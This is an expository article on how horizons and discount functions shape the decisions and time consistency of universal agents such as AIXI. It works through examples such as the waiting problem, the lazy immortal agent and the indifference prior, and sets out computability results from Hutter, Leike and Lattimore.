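# Horizons, discount functions and time consistency in universal agents

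## The universal agent and why it needs a horizon

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that can learn to act well in any environment whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter set out in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No computer, however fast, could carry out the calculation that defines AIXI. It serves as an ideal case, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

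AIXI always takes the action that maximises expected future reward. This does not specify how far ahead rewards count or how much a late reward weighs against an early one. Depending on these choices, the same agent in the same environment may carry out a plan, drop it halfway, or put off acting for ever.

### Agent, environment and value

At step $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, the environment responds with an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and step $k+1$ begins. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and whose observations are camera and sensor data. Its reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

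The history $h_{<k} = a_1 o_1 r_1 \dots a_{k-1} o_{k-1} r_{k-1}$ lists every action, observation and reward before step $k$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including those the agent will never encounter. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and next action. This setting is very general. The environment may depend on the distant past, the agent may be unable to observe most of the environment's state, and there may be traps the agent can never escape.

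The value of a policy after a given history is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent follows that policy from then on. Suppose for now that the agent knows the environment and knows that step $m$ will be its last. It can then, in principle, find the best policy by working through every possible course of events up to step $m$ and picking the policy with the highest value.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) uses chess to show why an agent should look beyond the next reward. In his example, each step is one move, and the only reward is a 1 at the end of each game won. An agent that maximises only the next reward has no reason to prefer one opening move to another, and it plays terribly. An agent that looks ahead much further than the length of a typical game tries to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can.

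### When the environment is unknown

In the cases of interest the agent does not know its environment. AIXI's answer is to consider all computable environments at once and to give the simpler ones more weight. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity: the complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. The universal mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average

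$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu .$$

Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its starting weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1024, and a 20-bit program gives about a millionth. As the history grows, environments that gave low probability to what happened lose weight to those that predicted it well. If the true environment is computable, the predictions of $\xi$ along the agent's actual history converge to the true probabilities.

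AIXI plans with $\xi$ in place of the unknown environment. At step $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1} r_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(o_k r_k \dots o_m r_m \mid h_{<k},\,a_k\dots a_m).$$

Computer scientists call this pattern of alternating maxima and averages expectimax. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The term on the far right is the total reward of one possible future, multiplied by the probability that $\xi$ assigns to that future. The innermost sum adds up these products over everything the environment might do at the last step, $m$. The maximum in front of it picks the best last action, given the history up to that point. The formula repeats this sum and maximum for each earlier step, back to the present, with the best later actions already settled. The agent then performs only the first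 action, observes what the environment does, and repeats the calculation with a history one step longer.

Maxima and sums have to alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose two steps remain. The left button gives a reward of 0.6 now and nothing afterwards. The right button gives nothing now but lights a red or a green lamp, each with probability one half, and at the next step the agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses the button of that colour. If the agent had to fix both presses in advance, it could expect only 0.5 from the right button. But it sees the lamp before its second press, so the inner maximum is 1 for either colour, and the right button is worth 1, which is more than the left button's 0.6.

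That holds when the calculation covers two steps. If it stops after one step, the left button is worth 0.6 and the right button 0, so the agent presses left. Its beliefs about the environment are the same in both cases, and only $m$ has changed.

### Sums without end

The formula needs a value for $m$, and usually there is no obvious one. As Hutter notes in the 2003 article, people rarely know in advance how long they will run an agent, since that often depends on how good its outputs are. A natural alternative would be to have no last step and sum rewards forever.

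Over an endless future, the sum of rewards may be infinite. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, and another earns a reward of 1 at every tenth step and nothing in between. The first earns about ten times as much over any long finite stretch, but both totals are infinite in the end. So is the total of a third policy that earns nothing for its first million steps and then copies the second. An agent told to maximise the total therefore has no basis for choosing among the three.

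There are two ways out. One is to cut the sum off after a certain number of steps, which is the horizon in the strict sense. The other is to keep all future rewards but multiply them by weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite. A single notation covers both. Write $d(k,t)$ for the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to the reward of step $t$. It then maximises the expected value of

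$$\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d(k,t)\, r_t .$$

Cutting off is the case in which every weight is 1 or 0. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, introduced weights of this general form to extend the discounted-utility model that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. In Samuelson's tradition, the weight depends only on the delay, $t-k$. Lattimore and Hutter also let it depend on the agent's age, so an agent can, for instance, become less short-sighted as it grows older.

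Two families of weights matter most. With a sliding discount, $d(k,t)$ depends only on the delay, so a reward three steps away gets the same weight whether the agent is at step 5 or step 5,000. With a fixed-date discount, $d(k,t)=\gamma_t$ for every $k$, so the reward at step 100 gets the same weight whether the agent is deciding at step 1 or step 99. The two simplest ways of cutting off the sum belong to different families. A fixed lifetime counts rewards equally up to a set final step, which makes it a fixed-date discount. A receding horizon always counts the same number of upcoming rewards, which makes it a sliding discount.

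| Weight given to the reward of | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, $m=3$, deciding at step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed lifetime, $m=3$, deciding at step 2 | past | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Receding horizon of 2 steps, deciding at step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Receding horizon of 2 steps, deciding at step 2 | past | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At step 2 the two agents weigh the future identically, but the agent with the receding horizon gave no weight to step 3 at step 1 and now gives it full weight. This raises the question of whether such a shift can make an agent abandon its own plan. An agent is time consistent if the plan that is best by its current weights stays best by its weights at every later step.

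For fixed-date discounts there is a standard way of writing the value. Let $\Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \dots$ be the total weight that remains from step $k$ onward, and assume that it is finite. The normalised value of a policy at step $k$ is the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma_t\, r_t .$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_k$ scales the score of every policy by the same factor, so it does not change what the agent does at step $k$, but it makes scores comparable over time. A constant reward of 0.7 has value 0.7 at every step, and no value falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Without the division, values would shrink towards zero over time because less weight would remain. For a fixed lifetime, $\gamma_t$ is 1 up to step $m$ and $\Gamma_k = m-k+1$, so the normalised value is the average of the rewards still to come. *General Discounting versus Average Reward*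 (Hutter, 2006) uses this form for essentially arbitrary weights, and an appendix to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the agent's return in the same way.

The normalised value also has a useful step-by-step form. If $V_k$ is the value at step $k$ along some fixed sequence of rewards, then

$$V_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_k}\, r_k + \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_k}\, V_{k+1}.$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so today's value is a weighted average of today's reward and tomorrow's value, and the discount determines the weights.

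### Geometric discounting

Geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, is by far the most common choice. The remaining weight is $\Gamma_k = \gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, and the normalised weight of a reward at step $t$ is $(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t-k}$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, an agent at step 10 has raw weights of 1/1024, 1/2048 and so on, which add up to 1/512. After normalisation they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the same as at step 1. Geometric discounting is therefore both a fixed-date discount and, up to a constant factor, a sliding one.

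Geometric discounting has a natural interpretation in terms of survival. Suppose that the agent does not discount, but that after each step it continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops for good. The chance that it is still there to collect a reward $n$ steps from now is $\gamma^n$, so its expected total of undiscounted rewards equals the geometrically discounted total of an agent that never stops. The agent that may stop can expect to collect $1/(1-\gamma)$ rewards, including the present one, which is 20 rewards for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Lattimore and Hutter mention this justification along with two others, that geometric weights are easy to handle mathematically and that they model a fixed rate of interest.

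*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of an environment that may terminate. At each step the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but choosing 2 carries a one-half chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. An agent that always chooses 1 has value 1. Always choosing 2 would have value 2 if there were no risk of termination. With the risk, the agent receives the reward of step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so the effective weight on that reward is $4^{-t}$ and the value drops to 2/3. A constant risk of termination has the same effect on the sum as a second geometric discount.

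The survival reading explains what $\gamma$ means, but it can't be used to choose $\gamma$ unless the risk is known. Hutter himself objected in 2003 that geometric discounting replaces the arbitrary last step $m$ with an arbitrary time scale, $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives almost no weight to anything several hundred steps away, and the theory of $\xi$ provides no reason to choose 0.95 over 0.9999.

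### The parameter that the theory leaves open

The abstract of Hutter's 2000 paper describes a "parameterless theory" of universal artificial intelligence, but in the body he writes that the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model lies in the choice of the horizon function, which sets how many future rewards to count at each step. He kept this sentence in the 2003 article.

Hutter had described most of the problem by 2000. He wrote that the agent should use its lifetime as the horizon if it is known, and that otherwise one can damp future rewards, for example by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is geometric discounting with $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$. This factor introduces the time scale $1/\lambda$, and Hutter concluded that every form of damping introduces some time scale. He also considered an infinite horizon and weights that fall off as a power of the step number, but neither satisfied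 him. Learning raised a further concern, because the proof that $\xi$ approximates the true environment well applied only when the history was much longer than the stretch of future the agent was trying to predict. An agent that plans for its whole lifetime from the first step never meets that condition.

Hutter left open how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought any large and simple number might do as the last step, and suggested $2^{2^{16}}$, but he also thought the horizon might turn out to be a central topic for planning in any AI system. The 2003 article repeats this doubt almost word for word. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, still list the choice as an input. They write that for tasks without a set end, the trade-off between short-term and long-term reward has no unique optimal solution, and someone has to specify a horizon or a discounting scheme.

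AIXI has at least two significant free choices, the discount and the initial weights in $\xi$. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Hutter took this dependence to be slight, but Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Experience can at least sometimes correct the weights, because they express beliefs about the world, but no observation bears on the discount, which expresses how much the agent cares about later rewards.

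### The waiting example

A very simple environment is enough to distinguish the various horizons and discounts. At each step, the agent can wait or leave. Waiting gives no reward, so an agent that never leaves gets 0. Leaving at step $k$ gives a single reward of $k/(k+1)$, with no rewards afterward. The reward is 1/2 for leaving at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and 0.99 at step 99. Hutter used a version of this environment in 2006 with rewards of $(k-1)/k$, and Lattimore and Hutter used one with the rewards given here.

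Nothing in this environment is random or hidden, and the agent knows the rules from the start, so if it does badly, the cause is how it weighs the future, not what it believes. Waiting one more step always increases the reward for leaving, but by less each time. The increase is 1/6 at step 1, 1/12 at step 2, and $1/((k+1)(k+2))$ at step $k$. The reward approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no step gives the largest reward for leaving. A sensible agent should still leave at some point, preferably when it had planned to.

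## A fixed lifetime

The simplest way to complete AIXI's definition is to name a last step. An agent with a fixed lifetime $m$ chooses, at each step $k$, the action that maximises the expected value of

$$r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m .$$

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, and nothing that happens after step $m$ affects its utility.

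Such an agent keeps to its plans. At step 1 it picks the policy with the highest expected total reward over its whole life. By step $k$ it has already collected $r_1$ to $r_{k-1}$, which it can't change, so the policy that maximises the expected remaining reward also maximises the expected total. The relative weights of the remaining rewards also stay the same. Hutter noted in 2003 that, for a constant $m$, recalculating at every step gives the same behaviour as choosing a policy once at the start.

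The remaining horizon, $m-k+1$, shrinks by one with every step, which makes the agent less willing to give up reward now for more later. Suppose $m=100$ and the agent earns 0.5 per step. Once in its life, it is offered 0.55 at every later step in exchange for giving up the current step's reward. Accepting at step $k$ means losing 0.5 now and gaining $0.05\,(100-k)$ in total later, so the agent accepts at step 89 or earlier and refuses at step 91 or later. These choices are time consistent, because the policy the agent chose at step 1 already included refusing a late offer.

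At step $m$, the agent considers only the reward for that step. It will choose an action that gives a reward of 0.51 and ruins all later rewards over one that gives 0.50 and leaves them intact. After step $m$, all policies have value 0, so the definition no longer determines what the agent does.

In the waiting example, leaving at step $k$ gives a reward of $k/(k+1)$, which increases with $k$. Delay within the lifetime is not penalized, so the agent plans from the first step to leave at the last step, $m$, and follows that plan. Its reward is $m/(m+1)$, which is about 0.909 for $m=10$ and about 0.990 for $m=100$.

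### Choosing the last step

Waiting until step $m$ is best only if $m$ is the agent's actual lifetime. Suppose an agent with $m=100$ is in the waiting example and its users switch it off after step 60. It gets nothing, although it could have had 0.984 by leaving at step 60. If they instead let it run to step 200, it gets only 0.005 less than it could have had, because it left at step 100. Overestimating the lifetime is therefore the worse error in this environment. In the investment example, underestimating it is worse, because the agent turns down an exchange that would have kept producing reward long after step $m$.

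As Hutter objected, users rarely know $m$ in advance. The true last step depends on how well the agent's policy does, but the agent needs $m$ to work out that policy, so the problem is circular. An agent that saves its whole reward for step $m$ looks worthless at every earlier step, which gives its users good reason to stop it before then.

One could try to model this risk as part of the environment. If being switched off means a reward of 0 from then on, and the agent's beliefs give that event a realistic probability at each step, then $m$ only has to be an upper limit on the agent's lifetime. But the agent can't learn this probability from having been switched off before, so it has to infer it from other evidence or rely on the starting weights in $\xi$.

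By 2006 Hutter thought a different objection more serious, that a plain sum ignores whether reward comes early or late. Ten rewards of 1 followed by ninety zeros have the same total as ninety zeros followed by ten rewards of 1. The agent will also accept any delay that fits into its lifetime for any gain, however small. In the waiting example with $m=100$, it waits from step 99 to step 100 for an extra 0.0001. Hutter granted that ignoring the timing of reward may be acceptable when $m$ is finite, though it can be catastrophic when $m$ is infinite. In his 2003 article, he wrote that users often don't want good outputs to come much later for a marginal gain.

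Lattimore and Hutter also object that a fixed lifetime leaves theorists no long-run limit to study, because rewards stop counting at step $m$. Many results about learning agents concern this limit, for instance whether an agent that starts out ignorant eventually does as well as one that knew the environment all along.

Hutter suggested $2^{2^{16}}$ as the last step. This is 2 to the power 65,536, which has 19,729 decimal digits. A very short program can print it, so it carries almost no information about any particular task. It is also far larger than any lifetime Hutter had in mind. His 2003 article gives $2^{32}$, about four billion steps, as the order of magnitude for the life of a human-level agent.

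The choice of lifetime does matter in the waiting example, despite Hutter's doubt. An agent with $m=2^{2^{16}}$ waits for $2^{2^{16}}$ steps, so no user will ever see it leave. A huge lifetime also makes the agent rely on $\xi$ far beyond the range where it is proved accurate. Hutter (2000) suggested in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* that this might do little harm, because errors about the remote future might act like random noise whose influence on the present action fades with distance. He could prove this only for environments that split into independent episodes.

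### Tasks in which the last step hardly matters

Sequence prediction is the clearest such task. At each step the agent predicts the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its guesses don't affect the sequence, and the reward reveals the true bit either way. A worse guess now therefore can't increase later rewards, so the agent maximises the total by maximising each reward separately. If it knows the probabilities that govern the sequence, it makes the same predictions whether its horizon is one step or a million.

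For the agent that plans with $\xi$, Hutter analysed only the one-step horizon. He showed that on a computable sequence whose shortest program has $K$ bits, the agent makes at most a constant times $2^{K}$ wrong predictions, because each mistake rules out at least one program of roughly that length or shorter, and there are only about $2^{K}$ of them. This bound is weak. For a 20-bit program it allows a constant times a million mistakes, and Hutter suspected that the true number grows only in proportion to $K$. He also stressed that a one-step horizon is not a general solution for AIXI, which needs one choice of horizon that works for every kind of task.

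In repeated games, a one-step horizon is too short, but a horizon as long as the longest game is enough. Suppose that each game lasts at most $n$ moves and that nothing carries over from one game to the next. The agent's move then affects only the rewards of the current game. Rewards from later games add the same amount to the value of every move, so they don't change which move is best. Hutter showed that every horizon of at least $n$ steps leads to the same move, and that against a perfect opponent this is the move that game theory recommends.

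A fixed lifetime meets this condition until close to the end. If $m$ falls in the middle of a game and the only reward comes when the game is over, the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another in that last game. The result also assumes that the agent knows the rules. An agent that has to learn them carries what it has learned from one game to the next.

### The indifference prior

A finite lifetime also leaves AIXI vulnerable to a bad choice of programming language, on which the weights in $\xi$ depend. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed, for any finite $m$, a language for which every policy is optimal. They call the resulting weights the indifference prior.

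The construction is easiest to follow with two actions, left and right. In the new language, every program starts with $m$ extra bits, $s_1 \dots s_m$, followed by an ordinary environment program. The environment receives the agent's action at step $k$ unchanged if $s_k$ is 0, and receives the opposite action if $s_k$ is 1. All $2^m$ strings of extra bits have the same length, so each gets the same weight in combination with any given environment.

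Whichever button the agent presses, half of the weight belongs to programs in which the environment receives a left press and half to programs in which it receives a right press. Both actions therefore lead to exactly the same probabilities for every observation and reward. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own bit, and learning about $s_1$ gives the agent no information about $s_2$. Since no action has any expected effect up to step $m$, and rewards after step $m$ don't count, the agent's behaviour depends entirely on its rule for breaking ties.

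Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural. It has to be designed for one particular lifetime, and its shortest program has more than $m$ bits. If the lifetime grows but the language stays the same, the result fails, because the bits scramble only the first $m$ actions. The longer the lifetime, the more contrived the language has to be. For $m=2^{2^{16}}$, even the simplest environment would need a program of more than $2^{2^{16}}$ bits.

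The same paper shows that, for every policy, some choice of weights makes that policy the only optimal one up to step $m$, as long as the agent has followed it so far. These weights favour an environment that gives zero reward forever after the first departure from the policy. Discounting over an infinite future gives only partial protection, because the weights can still make AIXI score as close as one likes to any chosen computable policy in every environment. The main fault is therefore the freedom to choose the weights, though a finite lifetime allows AIXI to imitate the policy exactly instead of closely.

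### Is a finite lifetime easier to compute?

A last step might at least make the agent easier to compute, since it has only finitely many steps to plan for. Leike and Hutter (2015) examined this in *On the Computability of AIXI* using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are beyond what an ordinary computer could solve with unlimited time.

The lowest level, $\Delta_1$, contains the problems that a program can solve by running, stopping and giving the right answer. On level $\Delta_2$, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell in general whether it has settled yet. Problems on this level are called limit computable. One example is whether a given program ever halts. One can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. Level $\Delta_3$ requires the same kind of guessing with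 the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a program halts. Level $\Delta_4$ requires a stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be no higher than $\Delta_2$, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything above it.

For a single fixed $m$, the question would be trivial. A table of the best actions for the first $m$ steps is finite, so some program prints it, even if nobody knows which one. Leike and Hutter therefore ask for one procedure that works for every $m$.

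No version of AIXI is computable (level $\Delta_1$), whatever its horizon. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then there would be a computable environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program predicts, and gives a reward of 1 at every step once the agent does anything else. AIXI would learn that acting as predicted yields no reward. But $\xi$ gives this environment some positive weight, so the value of deviating can't fall below a certain positive amount. At some point AIXI would calculate that deviating is better, which contradicts the assumption. For a fixed lifetime $m$, the proof only needs $m$ to be large enough for AIXI to reach this point.

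Ties between actions partly determine how far above $\Delta_1$ the agent lies. Good enough approximations will eventually show which of two actions is better if their values differ, but no approximation can confirm that the values are equal. An agent that only has to come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value does not need to resolve ties, so it lies one level lower, even if the margin shrinks towards zero over time.

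### Iterative and recursive value

The rest depends on how one defines the value. Some programs in $\xi$ stop producing output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities that $\xi$ assigns to the possible next observations and rewards can therefore sum to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends.

The recursive value follows the step-by-step formula that links today's value to tomorrow's. Written out for an environment $\nu$, it is

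$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\;\sum_{o_k r_k\dots o_t r_t}\gamma_t\, r_t\;\nu(o_k r_k\dots o_t r_t \mid h_{<k},\pi).$$

Each reward is multiplied by the probability that events unfold in that way up to the step of that reward. The iterative value takes whole stretches of history instead:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\sum_{o_k r_k\dots o_n r_n}(\gamma_k r_k+\dots+\gamma_n r_n)\;\nu(o_k r_k\dots o_n r_n \mid h_{<k},\pi).$$

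Here the multiplier is the probability of the complete history up to the cut-off $n$. A history that ends at step 5 has no continuation to step 100, so the sum for $n = 100$ leaves out all its rewards, including those the agent received before the end. As $n$ grows without limit, only rewards in histories that never end still count, so using the iterative value amounts to assuming that the interaction goes on forever.

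Leike and Hutter give an example in which this leads to a clearly bad choice. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The first action is a hundred times better by the recursive value but worth 0 by the iterative value, so an agent that maximizes the iterative value chooses the second.

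The expectimax formula for AIXI with a last step $m$ is also iterative, but its cut-off stays at $m$, so a history only has to last until then. This makes the sum easier to compute, because a computer can approach it from below. With an infinite horizon, the computer has to follow the sum as the cut-off moves. Leike notes that the iterative sum does not always increase with the cut-off, because each extension may add rewards but also drop histories that have ended. The recursive sum never decreases, because rewards are never negative.

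The levels below are those that Leike and Hutter proved sufficient for each kind of agent.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI, iterative value, discounted | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI, recursive value, fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI, recursive value, discounted | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
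| Known environment that never ends, either value, fixed lifetime or discounted | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |

With the iterative value, a fixed lifetime lowers the agent by one level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter proved that the near-optimal discounted agent is not limit computable for some programming languages, whereas the near-optimal agent with a fixed lifetime is limit computable for every language. A fixed lifetime has no such advantage with the recursive value.

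The last row shows how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If the agent knows the environment, and the environment never ends, the two values coincide. A near-optimal discounted agent can then stop calculating at the point beyond which less than $\varepsilon/2$ of the remaining weight lies, so in practice it also plans up to a last step. The hierarchy ignores running time, which does depend on the length of the plan. With two actions and two possible responses per step, a full search over 20 steps covers $4^{20}$ histories, about a trillion.

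The iterative value came first because it naturally extends the search that chess programs use, and Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence used it to define AIXI with an infinite horizon. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) restated their results with the recursive value, which they call "arguably the correct one". They then no longer needed separate table rows for finite and infinite lifetimes.

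## An infinite horizon without discounting

A fixed lifetime requires a number $m$ that users rarely know. One way to avoid choosing $m$ is to let it grow without limit and keep every later reward at full weight. The total reward may then be infinite, so the agent can't simply maximise it. In his 2003 article, Hutter avoided this problem by taking the limit of the agent's actions instead of the limit of its values.

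### The limit of the best actions

Take some history up to step $k$ and work out the best next action for an agent with lifetime $m$, then for lifetime $m+1$, and so on. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, each lifetime gives one action $a_k^{(m)}$. The set

$$A_k^{(m)} = \{a_k^{(m)},\, a_k^{(m+1)},\, a_k^{(m+2)},\dots\}$$

contains every action that is best for lifetime $m$ or for some longer one. Raising $m$ can remove actions from this set but never add any. The set is never empty, and it has finitely many members, so it can shrink only a finite number of times. What remains are the actions that are best for infinitely many lifetimes, and Hutter's agent takes one of these. With two actions the argument is very short: infinitely many lifetimes share two answers, so at least one answer must occur infinitely often.

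This agent can make some choices that a maximiser of the infinite total cannot. For example, it prefers a reward of 1 at every step to a reward of 1 at every tenth step, because the first gives a larger total over every finite lifetime.

More than one action can be best for infinitely many lifetimes. Suppose the agent chooses once, at step 1, between the reward sequences 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …. The first has the higher total after 1, 5, 9, … steps and the second after 3, 7, 11, … steps, so Hutter's agent may take either.

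### The lazy immortal agent

Hutter considered this construction mathematically elegant, and it has no parameter to choose. He then gave an example in which it fails badly.

Each day the agent either works or rests. Work gives no reward, but $s$ days of work in a row earn the agent $s^2$ days of rest with a reward of 1 per day. Rest that the agent has not earned gives no reward.

Because the entitlement grows with the square of the working period, one long period is better than several short ones. With $m=110$, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Repeating 5 days of work and 25 of rest gives 90 over the same lifetime, and repeating 2 days of work and 4 of rest gives 72. In general the agent works for $s$ days, where $s+s^2=m$, and collects

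$$s^2 = m+\tfrac12-\sqrt{m+\tfrac14}.$$

For a finite lifetime, this is what a user would want. But the day the agent stops working depends on $m$. It is day 10 for a lifetime of 110 days, day 100 for 10,100 days, and day 1,000 for 1,001,000 days. On any given day, an agent with a long enough lifetime is still working. The limiting agent therefore works every day and its total reward is 0, the lowest possible. Hutter's heading for the example is "Immortal agents are lazy", even though this agent always works.

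The agent makes this mistake even though it knows the rules. Hutter expected an agent that plans with $\xi$ to discover the rules after trying both actions for a while, and then to make the same mistake. A good result is possible in this environment. An agent could work 1 day and rest 1, work 2 and rest 4, work 3 and rest 9, and so on. After ten such rounds it would have worked for 55 days and rested for 385, and its total reward would keep growing without limit.

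Hutter thought the failure arose because, unusually, today's reward in this environment can depend on actions from the very distant past. He conjectured, without proof, that the limit gives correct behaviour in environments that meet a condition he called weak separability, which this one may violate.

### No best time to leave

In the waiting example, the reward for leaving rises towards 1 without reaching it. Without discounting, leaving one step later is therefore always better, and no policy is optimal. Choosing the departure time at random doesn't help, because delaying every possible departure by one step would raise the expected reward.

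Hutter's construction still gives an answer. An agent with lifetime $m$ leaves at step $m$, so waiting is the best action at any step $k$ for every lifetime longer than $k$. The limiting agent therefore waits for ever and gets no reward.

There are two largely independent problems here. The lack of an optimal policy comes from the goal itself, so a cleverer agent could not overcome it. It does little harm in this environment, since leaving at step 99 comes within 0.01 of the upper limit. The collapse to 0 comes from the way the construction takes its limit, and it can happen even when an optimal policy exists.

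Adding a pension to the waiting example shows this. At step 1 only, the agent may give up waiting and instead receive 1/3 at step 1, 1/6 at step 2, 1/10 at step 3, and in general $2/((t+1)(t+2))$ at step $t$. These payments add up to exactly 1 over an infinite lifetime, so taking the pension is the only optimal policy. But by step $m$ the pension has paid only $m/(m+2)$, while waiting until step $m$ to leave yields $m/(m+1)$. Refusing the pension is therefore better for every finite lifetime. The limiting agent also refuses it and waits forever, so it receives 0 instead of 1.

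Settling for a nearly optimal result helps only if the agent commits to leaving at a particular step. Suppose it accepts any plan worth at least 0.99. At step 99, leaving is good enough, but so is waiting one more step and then leaving. The same is true at every later step, so the agent can wait forever. Its preferences never change, because each reward has weight 1 at every step. An agent whose horizon moves forward with it also waits forever, but its preferences do change, so it repeatedly abandons a plan to leave.

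One might instead discount geometrically and let $\gamma$ approach 1. In the waiting example, an agent with discount $\gamma$ leaves at the first step $k$ for which $(k+1)^2 \ge 1/(1-\gamma)$. This is step 9 for $\gamma=0.99$ and step 99 for $\gamma=0.9999$, and it again grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Hutter warned in 2006 that the limiting policy for $\gamma\to1$ can perform very poorly, like the one for $m\to\infty$.

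### Average reward

Another option is to rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless future. This works better for the lazy agent. Working forever has an average of 0, while the policy with ever longer rounds of work and rest has an average of 1 because the share of working days shrinks towards zero.

Hutter pointed out a weakness of the average. An agent can do whatever it likes for the first $k$ steps, follow an optimal policy afterwards, and have the same average as if it had been optimal throughout, at least where early mistakes do no lasting damage. Since this holds for every $k$, the agent never has a reason to start following an optimal policy now. In the waiting example, a single reward spread over infinitely many steps averages 0, so leaving at step 99 and never leaving have the same average.

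Hutter also considered the differential gain, which adds up how far the rewards exceed or fall short of their long-run average. Early losses then count again. But the sum may swing back and forth without settling, as the average itself may, and in that case it ranks nothing. In the waiting example it settles but brings back the original difficulty. The average is 0, so the differential gain is simply the total reward, and leaving later is always better. (How long-run averages relate to discounted values is a subject for a later section.)

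### Environments with a bounded total

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, kept the undiscounted sum and restricted the environments instead. They wanted a single number for any agent's intelligence, and the choice of discount can change which of two agents ranks higher. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at step 640 and stays ahead after that. A measure with an adjustable discount would be a family of measures that could rank such agents differently.

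Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value $V_\mu^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is then the plain expected sum of all rewards, and the agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi ,$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the bound. Simpler environments count for more, as they do in $\xi$.

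Without discounting, any preference for early reward has to be part of the environment. One of their examples is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom at step $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives no reward, but at the next step the agent slides down and receives $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the step at which it slides. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that starts climbing at once and never rests collects 1/3. The same behaviour earns half as much reward if it comes one step later, so the agent loses reward by delaying even though it does not discount.

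Some games limit rewards in this way, but the universe has no such rule, so the assumption is open to objection. Legg and Hutter answer that reward is an interpretation of what happens in the world, and that whatever does the interpreting could enforce the bound. They suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to do so. That answers the objection, but someone must still choose a discount when setting up the rewards, instead of when defining the agent.

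The bound also doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The waiting example belongs to the class because its total reward is less than 1, yet no policy is optimal in it. For $\Upsilon$, the bound guarantees that the scores have a least upper bound, but not that any policy reaches it, although Legg and Hutter write this limit as a maximum that AIXI attains. The measure can still compare given agents, since each has a definite, finite score.

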